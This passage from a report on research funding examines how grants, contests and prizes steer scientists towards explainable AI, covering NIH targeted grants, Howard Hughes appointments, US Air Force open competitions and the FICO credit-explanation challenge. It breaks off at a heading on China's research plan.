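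This is reassuring for a funder that fears paying more for worse research, but less reassuring about science as a whole, because productive scientists who answer a call would have been productive on another topic.

Myers's accounts differ on how long the change lasts. In 2019 he wrote that the effects on the amount and direction of research faded after four to five years. In his 2024 slides he answered "yes" to the question of whether redirections are persistent. The study's year-by-year estimates cover the five years after the award, so both statements could be true if "persistent" means lasting for most of that time. A funder should not count on a single grant affecting a scientist's research for more than five years.

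### What happens to rejected applicants

The gap in later publications between applicants who win a grant and those who don't depends on what the unsuccessful applicants do next. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. The NIH ranks applications by reviewers' scores and generally funds them in order until the money runs out. A proposal just above this cutoff is probably no better than one just below, so a jump in later publications at the cutoff is likely to be an effect of the money. Because the NIH sometimes funds proposals out of order, the study uses an applicant's position relative to the cutoff to predict who won.

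Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. In an earlier version of the study, they put the increase at 7%, which implies that applicants near the funding cutoff would have published around 14 papers without the grant. They suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant shift to another source of funding.

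If that is right, much of the work would have gone ahead with other funding, which the NIH's grant freed for another project, so $1.7 million is not the cost of one additional paper. The study also measures papers and citations, not topics. A rejected applicant who finds a new sponsor may have to work on what that sponsor wants, so a grant could greatly change what a scientist works on while hardly changing her output.

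In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) compared how far winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied moved towards the topics of 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but any difference between winners and rejected applicants was too small to distinguish from chance.

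Mancuso and Broström had expected the money to matter. They suggest that writing a proposal may shift people's work by giving them ideas and collaborators that they keep after a rejection. Alternatively, scientists who were already moving towards the topic may have been the ones who applied. The study cannot rule this out because it matched applicants with non-applicants only on their observable records. Myers's comparison of winners and losers is stronger because it relies on chance variation in budgets. Still, the Swedish result gives funders a reason not to assume that their grants caused winners' later papers on the topic.

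### Describing old work in new words

Researchers can also answer a call without changing what they do. A group that has studied image recognition for years might describe its next project as "explainable AI" because a funder is paying for that. Such relabelling is hard to police because the new description may be accurate. The group's heat maps of important pixels may well help to explain a decision, even if it would have made them anyway.

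Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at German and Australian universities about how they cope with their dependence on outside money. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Adaptation affected the content and quality of the research, not just its wording. Laudel's (2023) review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, lists ways of acquiring money separately from adapting the content of research. Relabelling is mostly a way of acquiring money, while a funder that wants new research hopes scientists will adapt the content.

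Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, also cites evidence that researchers who compete for funds tend to fit their agendas to programmes and avoid risky projects. Interviews like Laudel's can show that researchers adapt and how they do it, but not what share of a call's winners have changed only how they describe their work.

Relabelling also affects the statistics, because both Myers and the Swedish study measure topics from text. A scientist who adopts the call's terms in her abstracts will appear to have changed topic. If some of the movement Myers observed was only relabelling, a real change of topic costs even more than his estimates suggest. DARPA required user tests, which partly guarded against this, because a team that had only renamed its algorithm still had to test whether its explanations helped users.

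### The cost of losing proposals

According to the agencies' own figures from the early 2020s, the NIH funded about 21% of applications and the NSF about 28%. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*, used the economic theory of contests to work out how much science loses through this competition. Funders need proposals only to pick out good ideas, but applicants have to beat each other, so they keep polishing their proposals long after reviewers could have judged the ideas. When everyone does this, the ranking stays much the same and all the applicants lose research time.

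In a model of competition for grants, the wasted effort can be comparable to the total scientific value of the research that the programme supports, especially when the funder can pay for only a few proposals. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, a small programme can do more harm than good. These results are not measurements, and they depend on assumptions about how much effort people put in.

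The model also assumes that a losing proposal has almost no value, which may be an underestimate. Mancuso and Broström cite a study of 775 applicants to a Swiss scheme for interdisciplinary research. The applicants' output rose relative to that of similar non-applicants, whether or not they won.

Gross and Bergstrom propose two remedies. A funder could choose by lottery among all proposals above a certain standard, which reduces the reward for polishing them. Or it could fund researchers based on their past success, without requiring detailed proposals. The second remedy suits a funder content with the topics scientists already study, but it is poorly suited to a call meant to attract newcomers, who have no record in the subject.

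### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a university laboratory studies how to make image-recognition networks reliable in bad weather. It has time to write one proposal. It can apply to an open competition with its own topic, or to a targeted call on interpretability. The value of applying is

V = p × (A − S) − C,

where A is the award, p the chance of winning, S the switching cost, which the laboratory pays only if it wins, and C the cost of writing the proposal.

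In the open competition, the award is $600,000, the chance of winning is 25%, the proposal takes $20,000 of staff time and there is no switching cost, so V is $130,000. The interpretability call offers the same award and a higher chance of winning, 30%, because fewer groups qualify. But its proposal costs $30,000, since the laboratory has to read a new literature and run pilot experiments, and a win would mean $200,000 of retraining and lost output. V is only $90,000, so the laboratory stays with its own topic.

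The funder can change the call in several ways. In the last two rows of the table, the call's total budget and number of applicants stay the same.

| Change to the interpretability call | Value to the laboratory | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | Own topic |
| Proposal costs nothing to write | $120,000 | Own topic |
| Award rises to $750,000 | $135,000 | Interpretability |
| Switching cost falls to $50,000 | $135,000 | Interpretability |
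| Twice as many awards of half the size | $30,000 | Own topic |
| Half as many awards of twice the size | $120,000 | Own topic |

A simpler application form helps but is not enough. Cutting a laboratory's switching cost by $150,000 is worth as much to it as a $150,000 larger award, but may cost the funder less. Raising the award for ten winners would cost $1.5 million, while shared software and a training course might help all ten for less.

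Spreading the money over more, smaller awards makes the call much less attractive, because each winner must cover the full cost of switching topic from a smaller sum. Concentrating the money makes the call more attractive, but brings it closer to the competition for a few large awards that Gross and Bergstrom warn about.

The laboratory could also relabel its weather project as interpretability research. If doing so costs $25,000, with no switching cost and the same 30% chance of success, V is $155,000, which is higher than for either honest option. If reviewers recognise relabelled proposals and halve their chance of success, V falls to $65,000. A bigger award attracts relabelled projects as well as real changes of topic, so it buys new research only if reviewers can tell the two apart.

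A second call would be cheaper to fill because a laboratory that has already switched topics does not pay to switch again. If its next proposal cost only $20,000 to write, the original terms would now be worth $160,000 to it. Without a second call, the laboratory has little reason to stay on the new topic, which is one possible explanation for the fading that Myers described in 2019. The length of the first grant and the freedom it allows may also matter.

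The example also assumes that a laboratory will switch topic for an award about a quarter larger, whereas the biomedical scientists Myers studied needed a fourfold increase to make a modest change.

### From biomedicine to machine learning

Some switching costs are probably lower in machine learning. A group that moves from image recognition to interpretability can keep its processors and most of its programming skills, and download an open-weight model for free. The recent surge in papers on mechanistic interpretability would be hard to explain if each new author had needed millions of dollars to switch. Many of those authors may have been students, who have less to give up. Myers's estimates cover scientists who have already published, so we can infer little from them about the cost of attracting someone who has not yet chosen a field.

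Other costs, such as learning to run experiments on people or paying for the computing power to study the largest models, may be as high as in medicine.

An NIH applicant who is turned down may go to another public agency or a charity, but a machine learning researcher may also get money or a job from a company. That could make the effect of a grant on the number of papers even smaller than Jacob and Lefgren found. It could also make the effect on topics larger, if the company would have had the researcher work on something else.

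There seems to be no study of computer science comparable to Myers's. Recent work on the economics of research funding, such as *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025), concerns how money and other resources are spread across researchers rather than what they study.

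## Long, free grants against short, specified ones: the Howard Hughes institute, the NIH and the US Air Force

A funder has to decide how long to pay researchers and how closely to specify their work. Many funders believe that long, flexible support leads to bolder science. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity and one of the largest private funders of biomedical research, recently lengthened its awards from five years to seven for this reason. But Myers and Tham found that very few of about 222,000 grants to large US universities between 2000 and 2012 lasted more than six years.

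The economist Gustavo Manso developed a theory of why the terms might matter. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a scientist works for two periods. Her usual method yields one good paper in each. A new method has a 30% chance of yielding three good papers in each period. If it fails, she produces no good papers in the first period and goes back to her usual method for the second.

- The usual method yields 1 + 1 = 2 papers.
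- The new method yields 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 papers on average.
- If the funder drops anyone who has no paper after the first period, the new method yields only 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.8.

A scientist who wants to publish as much as possible will try the new method if her funder is forgiving, but not if it is strict. If the new method had only a 10% chance of working, however, it would yield 1.5 papers on average even with a forgiving funder, and she would stay with the old one. The funder also has to reward success eventually, or she has little reason to work hard at either method.

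### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this theory by comparing two sources of funding for American biologists. A Hughes investigator stays in her university laboratory, but the institute employs her and pays for much of her research. Most of her colleagues depend on the standard NIH project grant. The table shows the terms at the time of the study.

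| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, renewable | Usually three to five years, renewable |
| What reviewers judge | The scientist | The proposed project |
| First renewal | Fairly lenient | As strict as any other |
| After a failed renewal | Money tapers off over two years | Money stops when the grant ends |
| Change of course | At the scientist's discretion | Within the aims of the proposal |

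The contrast is less sharp in practice, because NIH grantees can usually change their methods and sometimes their aims. But when they apply again, they have to show a panel results from the project they proposed, so a failed project puts the next grant at risk.

Comparing Hughes investigators with the average NIH grantee would be pointless, since the institute picks from a small elite. Azoulay and his co-authors instead compared 73 scientists whom it appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but held no Hughes appointment. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from her earlier record, and gave more weight to prizewinners who looked like probable appointees. They then compared how much each group changed:

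effect = (H₁ − H₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where H is the average output of the Hughes group, C is the weighted average of the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for the years before and after appointment. If one group was already publishing more, the subtraction removes that constant difference.

The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of failures by 35%. The study counted a paper as a failure if it had fewer citations, after allowing for age, than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment.

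Azoulay and colleagues also found that Hughes investigators moved further from their earlier topics and towards newer ones. They measured this with the subject keywords that professional indexers assign to each paper in the main medical database. A scientist therefore could not make old work look new simply by choosing fashionable keywords, although the wording of her paper could still influence the indexers.

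### Would they have done better anyway?

The main doubt about these results is that the institute may be good at spotting people who are about to do their best work. Its reviewers read candidates' plans and consult eminent scientists, so they know things a publication record does not show. If a biologist has just had an excellent idea, the institute may appoint her because of it, and the papers that follow will look like an effect of the appointment.

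Azoulay and colleagues gave three replies to the objection that the Hughes institute had simply chosen better scientists. After weighting, the two groups had similar records before the appointments and diverged only afterwards. The Hughes investigators also changed topic more, which skill at choosing scientists would not obviously explain. Finally, they failed more often, whereas scientists who were simply better than their peers should have failed less often.

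The 35% rise in failures does not show that the average paper became riskier, because a scientist who publishes 39% more papers with the same mix of hits and failures will also have 39% more failures. The rise does count against the idea that the institute had picked people whose work was improving across the board. The stronger evidence for bolder work is the top papers, which increased more than twice as fast as total output, and the change of topics.

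Even if the appointment caused the whole difference, the study cannot show which part of the appointment was responsible. Hughes investigators had more money, time and freedom, and Myers and Tham note that it is hard to credit the result to any one of these. Both groups consisted of exceptional young scientists, so a funder cannot assume that ordinary laboratories would respond in the same way. There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026, although the institute's later appointments would provide many more cases.

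### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

The US Air Force's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small firms contracts for early-stage research, comes closer to isolating the effect of freedom of topic. Traditionally, the Air Force specified topics in great detail, such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In May 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

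*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force added up the scores. The available budget set the cutoff score for winning. The study compares firms on either side of this cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH applicants.

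The researchers estimated that winning a specified award lowered the chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 8.6 percentage points, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect of winning an open award was 20 points higher, so an open award raised the chance by 11.4 points, or about two thirds of the average for all applicants. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Specified awards improved none of these outcomes. Their only apparent benefit to winners was a better chance of another award from the same programme, and the evidence for that was weak.

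The open awards achieved this with about $50,000 over three months, while the specified awards paid $150,000 over nine. Longer support therefore can't explain the difference. In the Hughes study, long support and freedom came together, but this result suggests that freedom can help even when the support is short.

Open competitions attracted younger firms and more that already had venture capital, so differences between the firms might explain the result. Howell and colleagues found that controlling for a firm's age, size and type of technology hardly changed the estimates. They also used software to measure how much the proposals for each specified topic varied. Winners on topics with widely varied proposals went on to patent more than winners on topics with similar proposals. They then studied 507 firms that had applied for a specified award and later for an open one. Among these firms,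 an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points, but its effect on venture capital was no longer clear once they added controls.

Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers, attributes the success partly to ideas that the Air Force did not know to ask for. A firm could adapt something it was already developing for civilian customers, then show investors that the military was interested. Of the four researchers, Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell held an unpaid post at the Defense Department. These ties gave them access to confidential scores but also make an independent replication more desirable. None seems to have appeared, though the study passed peer review at a leading economics journal in 2025 and the published version kept the main conclusions.

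The recipients were firms, which limits what a university funder can learn from the study. Professors rarely seek venture capital, and the funding agency does not usually become their customer. A university programme that copied the open competition would therefore lack the market that gave firms a reason to apply. The measure of military adoption also counts any later defence contract with the same firm, even for a different technology.

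The results do not show that specifying a topic is always harmful either. Howell had found large benefits from the US Department of Energy's awards to small firms, which also specify topics, though less narrowly. Targeted NIH grants did not reduce output in Myers's study. A call for work on brain tumours in children leaves a scientist far more freedom than a call for a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. DARPA's 2016 call fell between the two, since it fixed the purpose but not the method.

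### What professors would do with more money or more time

Myers and Tham asked researchers about hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. Their survey ran from October 2022 to March 2023 and covered professors in all disciplines at about 150 US institutions. They emailed 131,672 people, about 3% of whom completed the survey, and analysed the answers of 4,175 who did research.

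Each professor imagined receiving a grant that she could spend on any research project. The survey software randomly set the grant's size between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. She then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let her make. The table shows the share of professors who chose each change and, calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates, how many percentage points that share would rise or fall if the grant were twice as long or twice as large.

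| Change in research | Share choosing it | Grant twice as long | Grant twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Most of these shifts are too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions are that professors with longer or larger grants cared less about speed, and those with larger grants were more likely to expand their existing work. Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks. The effect of doubling the length was about seven points greater for them than for professors without tenure, who may face a tenure decision long before a ten-year grant runs out.

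This fits the Hughes result better than it first appears, since the scientists the institute appoints usually have tenure or can expect it. But the effects are far smaller than the near-doubling of top papers. By the same estimates, the institute's move from five years to seven would shift tenured professors' plans by only a few points.

In the second part of the survey, a donor offered a choice between two grants. The professor saw the size and length of the shorter one and the length of the longer one, and stated what size would make the longer one equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is proportional to

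A^γ × D^(1−γ),

and estimated γ at about 0.77. With γ at 1, professors would care only about money, and with γ at 0, only about time. The estimate implies that they valued a 1% increase in money more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. Starting from an average grant of about $780,000 over three and a half years, they would give up only about $57,000 for an extra year.

For example, the formula implies that a professor would be equally happy with $900,000 over three years or about $730,000 over six. A funder that switched to the longer grant could make 23% more awards from the same budget. But each laboratory would have about $122,000 a year instead of $300,000, which may not pay for the same staff.

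The NIH tried something similar in 2015 with a grant that ran about 30% longer than its standard one but paid perhaps 10% to 20% less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability and the freedom to change direction, while others feared they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving this grant instead of the standard one would change a researcher's chance of choosing any of the five strategies by only about one percentage point. They conclude that a grant's terms probably affect who applies more than how the winners work.

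People may not act the way they say they would in a hypothetical survey, and researchers who respond may differ from those who don't. Myers and Tham checked reported salaries against public records and adjusted for who had responded, which helps with these problems but doesn't fully solve them. More importantly, every hypothetical grant let researchers choose their topic and had no renewal review. The survey therefore measures what extra money or time adds for researchers who already have that freedom, not the value of the freedom itself or of tolerance for failure.

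### Long and short grants in interpretability

Interpretability researchers often abandon methods within a year or two. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into components that people can often name, became popular in late 2023. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave the autoencoders lower priority. A university group that applied in January 2024 for a three-year grant to develop the method might have started work that July, and would have had more than two years of the grant left when DeepMind's team reported its results.

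A shorter grant would have limited the loss, but so would freedom to change the plan. In a field that changes this fast, a long grant is riskiest when the funder also fixes the method. If the group could move to another method with the same aim, its students would keep their jobs and could still use much of what they had learned about running experiments on networks. Under a contract that specified a working sparse autoencoder, they might have to spend those two years finishing a tool that nobody wanted.

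Existing programmes range from twelve-year public research centres in Germany to the one-year projects of the US government's AI Forge. One reason for long grants is that a doctorate in the United States takes about five years. A one-year grant can pay for part of a student's training but gives the professor little basis for promising her a place. Some research also takes time however advanced the methods are, such as following how doctors use explanations over several years or maintaining software that other laboratories rely on.

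Short grants also make groups apply for funding more often. If a decision takes six months, then to avoid a gap, a group with a one-year grant has to apply for its next one with only six months of results. If each renewal has a 70% chance of success, the group's chance of winning the five renewals it needs for six unbroken years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The group has good reason to choose experiments that will produce something presentable by the sixth month, like the scientist with the strict funder in Manso's theory.

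The best argument for short grants is that a funder can't tell at the start which groups will do good work, and a small first award lets it find out before committing more. Short awards also free up funds for methods that did not exist when the programme began, which matters more in interpretability than in most of biology. A group testing whether a new method beats a simple baseline may need only a few months and an open-weight model.

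A funder can combine the two approaches by paying in stages. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, a review of economic research, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) emphasise staged grants as an effective way to get researchers to use money productively. The Hughes appointment was also staged, with a review after five years. Its distinguishing features were a lenient first review and a two-year wind-down period for scientists who failed.

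Staged funding would harm interpretability research if reviewers asked only whether the original method had worked. A group would then have a reason to keep quiet about flaws in its method, or not to look for them. Reviewers could instead judge whether the group had run a fair test, much as the Naval Research Laboratory scored DARPA's teams on the design of their experiments. A group that documented a failure well would then pass and could move on to something else.

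Even this might do little for the students and postdoctoral researchers who carry out much of the work, because they worry more about the publications they need for their next job than about the professor's grant. Myers and Tham found no sign that longer grants led even untenured professors to take more risks. A funder that wants junior researchers to take risks may do better to offer them fellowships that guarantee their salaries for several years, even if a project fails.

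## A prize contest: the FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge

A contest sponsor risks little money because it pays only for finished work. But it has to decide what counts as a good answer and how judges will recognise one, which is hard for explanations because people want different things from them. The 2018 FICO challenge on explaining credit decisions shows how much depends on those choices.

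FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, was the main sponsor. Quartz's *fico is running a competition with google* reported the launch in December 2017 and listed the partners as Google, Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT, UC Berkeley and UC Irvine. FICO had a commercial interest in explainable AI because US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. FICO (2018) warned that algorithms without explanations "cannot meet regulatory requirements, human scrutiny or customer expectations".

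### The task and the judging

FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the part of a house's value that they own outright. Applicants wanted between $5,000 and $150,000. The data included 23 facts from each applicant's credit records, such as the age of the oldest account and the share of accounts never overdue. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the first two years. About half did. In *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (Feurer, 2023), a cleaned copy of the data posted online, a model that always predicted the more common outcome would be right 52% of the time.

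In a call reposted by Data Science Central, the organisers asked for models with "both high accuracy and explainability" and for written explanations of how the trained model worked. The explanations might name the most important variables or describe the model's logic. The organisers said data scientists at FICO would evaluate them qualitatively.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the entry from a team led from Duke University, describes two further requirements. FICO wanted explanations of individual predictions as well as of the whole model. It also wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain variables rose. Without that constraint, a lender might have to tell an applicant that it had refused her because her credit history was too long.

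The main evaluation was a numerical test, which *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes based on a presentation by FICO. Judges who were data scientists with knowledge of the lending business saw each entry's explanations but not its predictions, and tried to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and the time they took for 30%.

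This is a reasonable test of whether someone understands a model, but the formula gives no credit for accurate predictions about borrowers. A model that predicted default for everyone would be very easy to guess. FICO would presumably have rejected such an entry, since its call asked for accuracy, but entrants gained nothing under the formula from making an acceptable model more accurate. The test also covered only one use of an explanation, which was predicting a model's next decision. DARPA's psychologists had treated this as separate from knowing when to overrule a system, which is mainly what a loan officer needs to know.

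### The winners

FICO gave first place to a team from IBM Research, second place and an honourable mention to New York University, and a separate FICO Recognition Award to Duke.

IBM had submitted two rules with three conditions each. Arya and colleagues, who work at IBM, report that the rules were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. IBM later released a simplified version of the method in a free toolkit. Its rules, which a judge can apply in seconds, predict default if an applicant's "external risk estimate" is 75 or lower and she has at most 17 accounts in good standing, or if the estimate is 72 or lower and she has more than 17.

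The New York team consisted of two undergraduates and a professor. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* describes how the students worked on the problem during a summer research programme, competing mostly against professional groups, industry laboratories and doctoral students. FICO therefore got a summer's work that the university had organised and supported. As students, they also had little to give up by switching to this problem.

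### Duke's transparent model

The Duke team included Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who disputes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that DARPA had assumed. By her account, the team found after about a week with the data that every method it tried, from neural networks to simple linear models, came within one percentage point of the others. So it built a model that people could read, instead of building a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) and then explaining it.

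The model sorts the 23 variables into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group produces its own estimate of the risk, and the model combines the ten estimates:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ)), then r = σ(b + Σ αₖ × rₖ).

Here fₚ(xₚ) is the number of points an applicant receives for variable p, rₖ is the risk estimate from group k, αₖ is that group's weight, and bₖ and b are constants. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

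For example, the model adds points when an applicant's external risk estimate, a summary score on which higher means safer, falls below certain thresholds. An applicant who scores 33 receives 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. The model then subtracts a fixed 1.094, which leaves 1.799. An applicant who scores 73 receives only the points for being below 76 and below 81, so she ends with 0.269 after the same subtraction. Because the training procedure does not allow negative points for these thresholds, a better score can never raise the predicted risk.

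Chen, Lin and colleagues later compared the model with standard alternatives in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). They split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing.

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's model | Yes | 73.8% |
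| XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | No | 73.2% |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum | Yes | 73.1% |
| IBM's rule method | Yes | 71.1% |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | No | 69.7% |

Accuracy varied by about two points between test parts, so the order of the top four means little. Except for IBM's, whose inputs the paper does not specify, the versions shown used data that the Duke team had converted into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the risk estimate was below 64. Preparing the data well mattered more than using a complicated model. On the original numbers, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and the best neural network to 69.9%.

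The Duke team had a stake in this result. Other researchers have since trained a neural network that reached 74.75% accuracy on the same data, while their explainable rules reached 70% to 72%. The evidence suggests that a model like Duke's loses little or no accuracy, and that a handful of rules loses two to four points. A loss of two points means 200 more mistakes in every 10,000 applications, which a bank might or might not accept in exchange for such simple rules.

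University-style and rule-based transparency also leave the model's inputs unexplained. The data's documentation describes the external risk estimate only as a "consolidated version of risk markers". A rejected applicant with an estimate of 33 could see exactly how Duke's model used that number, but not why she received it.

### How the contest's terms shaped the answers

In their call, the organisers asked for accurate models that people could understand, and a transparent model fits that description. Rudin later described the contest as an instruction to build a black box and explain it, and said that her team had not followed the rules, but the call does not support this. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues made the milder point that the guidelines did not necessarily ask for a fully interpretable model. IBM won with an even simpler model than Duke's, although Rudin believed that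 Duke's was the only interpretable entry.

Even so, in the call the organisers treated the explanation as separate from the model. They asked for a written account of a trained model's behaviour, which makes more sense for a model too complicated to read than for one people can read directly. Duke's best explanation was the model itself, which the team put in an interactive display where users could enter an applicant's details and open each of the ten groups to see the arithmetic. Rudin says the organisers decided after the deadline not to show judges any interactive displays. The judges therefore scored Duke's entry without seeing the main part of it. FICO also did its own evaluation of the entries and gave Duke its Recognition Award on that basis.

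The scoring formula then favoured models small enough to apply quickly by hand. Another entry might have won under a different formula. For example, Duke's display might have been more useful than two rules if FICO had asked rejected applicants to find a change that would get them approved, or loan officers to catch the model's mistakes. Nobody ran those tests, so the result shows only which entry best suited FICO's measure.

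The organisers framed the choice narrowly at the results session too. According to Rudin, they asked the audience to imagine needing cancer surgery and to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one person voted for the robot. The organisers did not offer an explainable robot with a 2% chance, although the entries about to win awards suggested that credit models, at least, could come close to combining explainability with accuracy.

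Chen and colleagues also wondered whether a fully transparent model was in FICO's interest, since the company might prefer to keep its method secret. They said they had perhaps served FICO's customers more than FICO. A sponsor that sells the kind of product being studied has reasons to ask for some answers and not others. A public funder could have used the same data with a different test.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

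In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data fit in a table whose columns already mean something to people, such as income or number of late payments. Whoever chooses the columns has already done much of the work of finding useful patterns, which leaves less for a complex model to find. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

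She and her colleagues give a similar example from criminal justice. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. A few rules about age, sex and number of earlier crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately.

The second part of the argument is that if a simple model imitating a bank's network agrees with it on every applicant, the bank can replace the network with the simple model. If the two disagree on some applicants, those applicants get a wrong explanation. The two may also reach the same decision for different reasons, as with the decision tree fitted to the loan network. Rudin argues that this happened when ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race. When her team used a more flexible approximation, the direct dependence on race disappeared, though race could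 still matter through its correlation with age and criminal history.

This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a model, but weaker against other kinds. "We would have approved the loan if your debt payments took 35% of your income" is a claim about the network that anyone with access can check by running the application again with that figure. Switching off part of a network to see what changes also tests the network itself. Such explanations can still mislead by leaving out other reasons, as Chen and colleagues point out, but they need not be false.

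Before funding work to explain a black-box model for tabular data, a funder should ask the applicant to show that a transparent model performs worse. Duke's team made this comparison in about a week.

### Does the argument extend to language models?

The usual reply is that Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data, while the most powerful AI systems work on text, images and sound. A single pixel or word fragment carries little meaning by itself, so the network has to learn meaningful features from millions of examples. Chen and colleagues used this difference to explain why a simple model was enough for the credit data.

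Rudin disputes the reply for images, saying in slides for the Philadelphia Federal Reserve that interpretable models can match black-box networks in computer vision. Her group's image classifiers compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, so a user can see which example led to the decision. But an ordinary network still calculates which parts are similar, and a user may not understand why it matched them.

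Nobody has shown a fully interpretable language model that performs as well as the leading ones. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported trying to make small language models more interpretable by training them with most of their weights fixed at zero. This made it easier to trace how the models completed simple tasks, but it also made them less capable for their size. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, although the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The trade-off between interpretability and performance, which was hard to find in FICO's data, therefore does appear in language models, at least with current methods.

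Rudin's argument might still apply to some uses of language models. A bank that uses one to decide loan applications from a table of credit records could use a transparent model instead. But the argument is little help to someone who wants to know why a general-purpose model already in use gives dangerous advice. That model has no transparent substitute, so they have to study the black box or do without an explanation.

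### Can prizes make a topic grow?

FICO's contest set a task, whereas most scientific prizes recognise work already done for other reasons. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* distinguishes purely honorary awards from those meant to pay for the winner's future research, such as MacArthur fellowships, which work much like unrestricted grants.

The best evidence that prizes affect what scientists study comes from prizes for existing work. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched topics associated with a prize to topics in the same discipline that had developed similarly beforehand but had no prize. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers, received 33% more citations and attracted 37% more newcomers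 than their matches. Growth was greater when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. Research funding did not account for the difference.

These gaps are large, but matching cannot establish that the prizes caused them. As with the Howard Hughes appointments, the selectors may know things that are not in the records, such as unpublished results suggesting that a topic is about to grow quickly. A prize could also enlarge one topic by drawing people away from another.

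There is no comparable estimate for contests like FICO's. The FICO contest's most lasting product is probably its dataset, which researchers still use to test explanation methods and which IBM built into its toolkit's tutorials. The dataset gave researchers a common problem on which anyone could compare methods, which DARPA's teams never had. However, it is poorly suited to comparing accuracy because so many methods perform almost equally well on it. A method that explains these credit decisions may also be useless on a network that had to learn its own features.

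## Long public programmes in China and Germany

Public research agencies in China and Germany are supporting explainable AI over much longer periods than the FICO contest, which had one task and one deadline. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a government body that funds basic research, sets new topics every year within a plan whose projects run from 2023 to 2029. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds a centre at two universities whose researchers chose the topic themselves, and its funding could continue until 2033. The two agencies support such different kinds of "explainable" AI that computer science is the main discipline their programmes share.

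### China's major research plan

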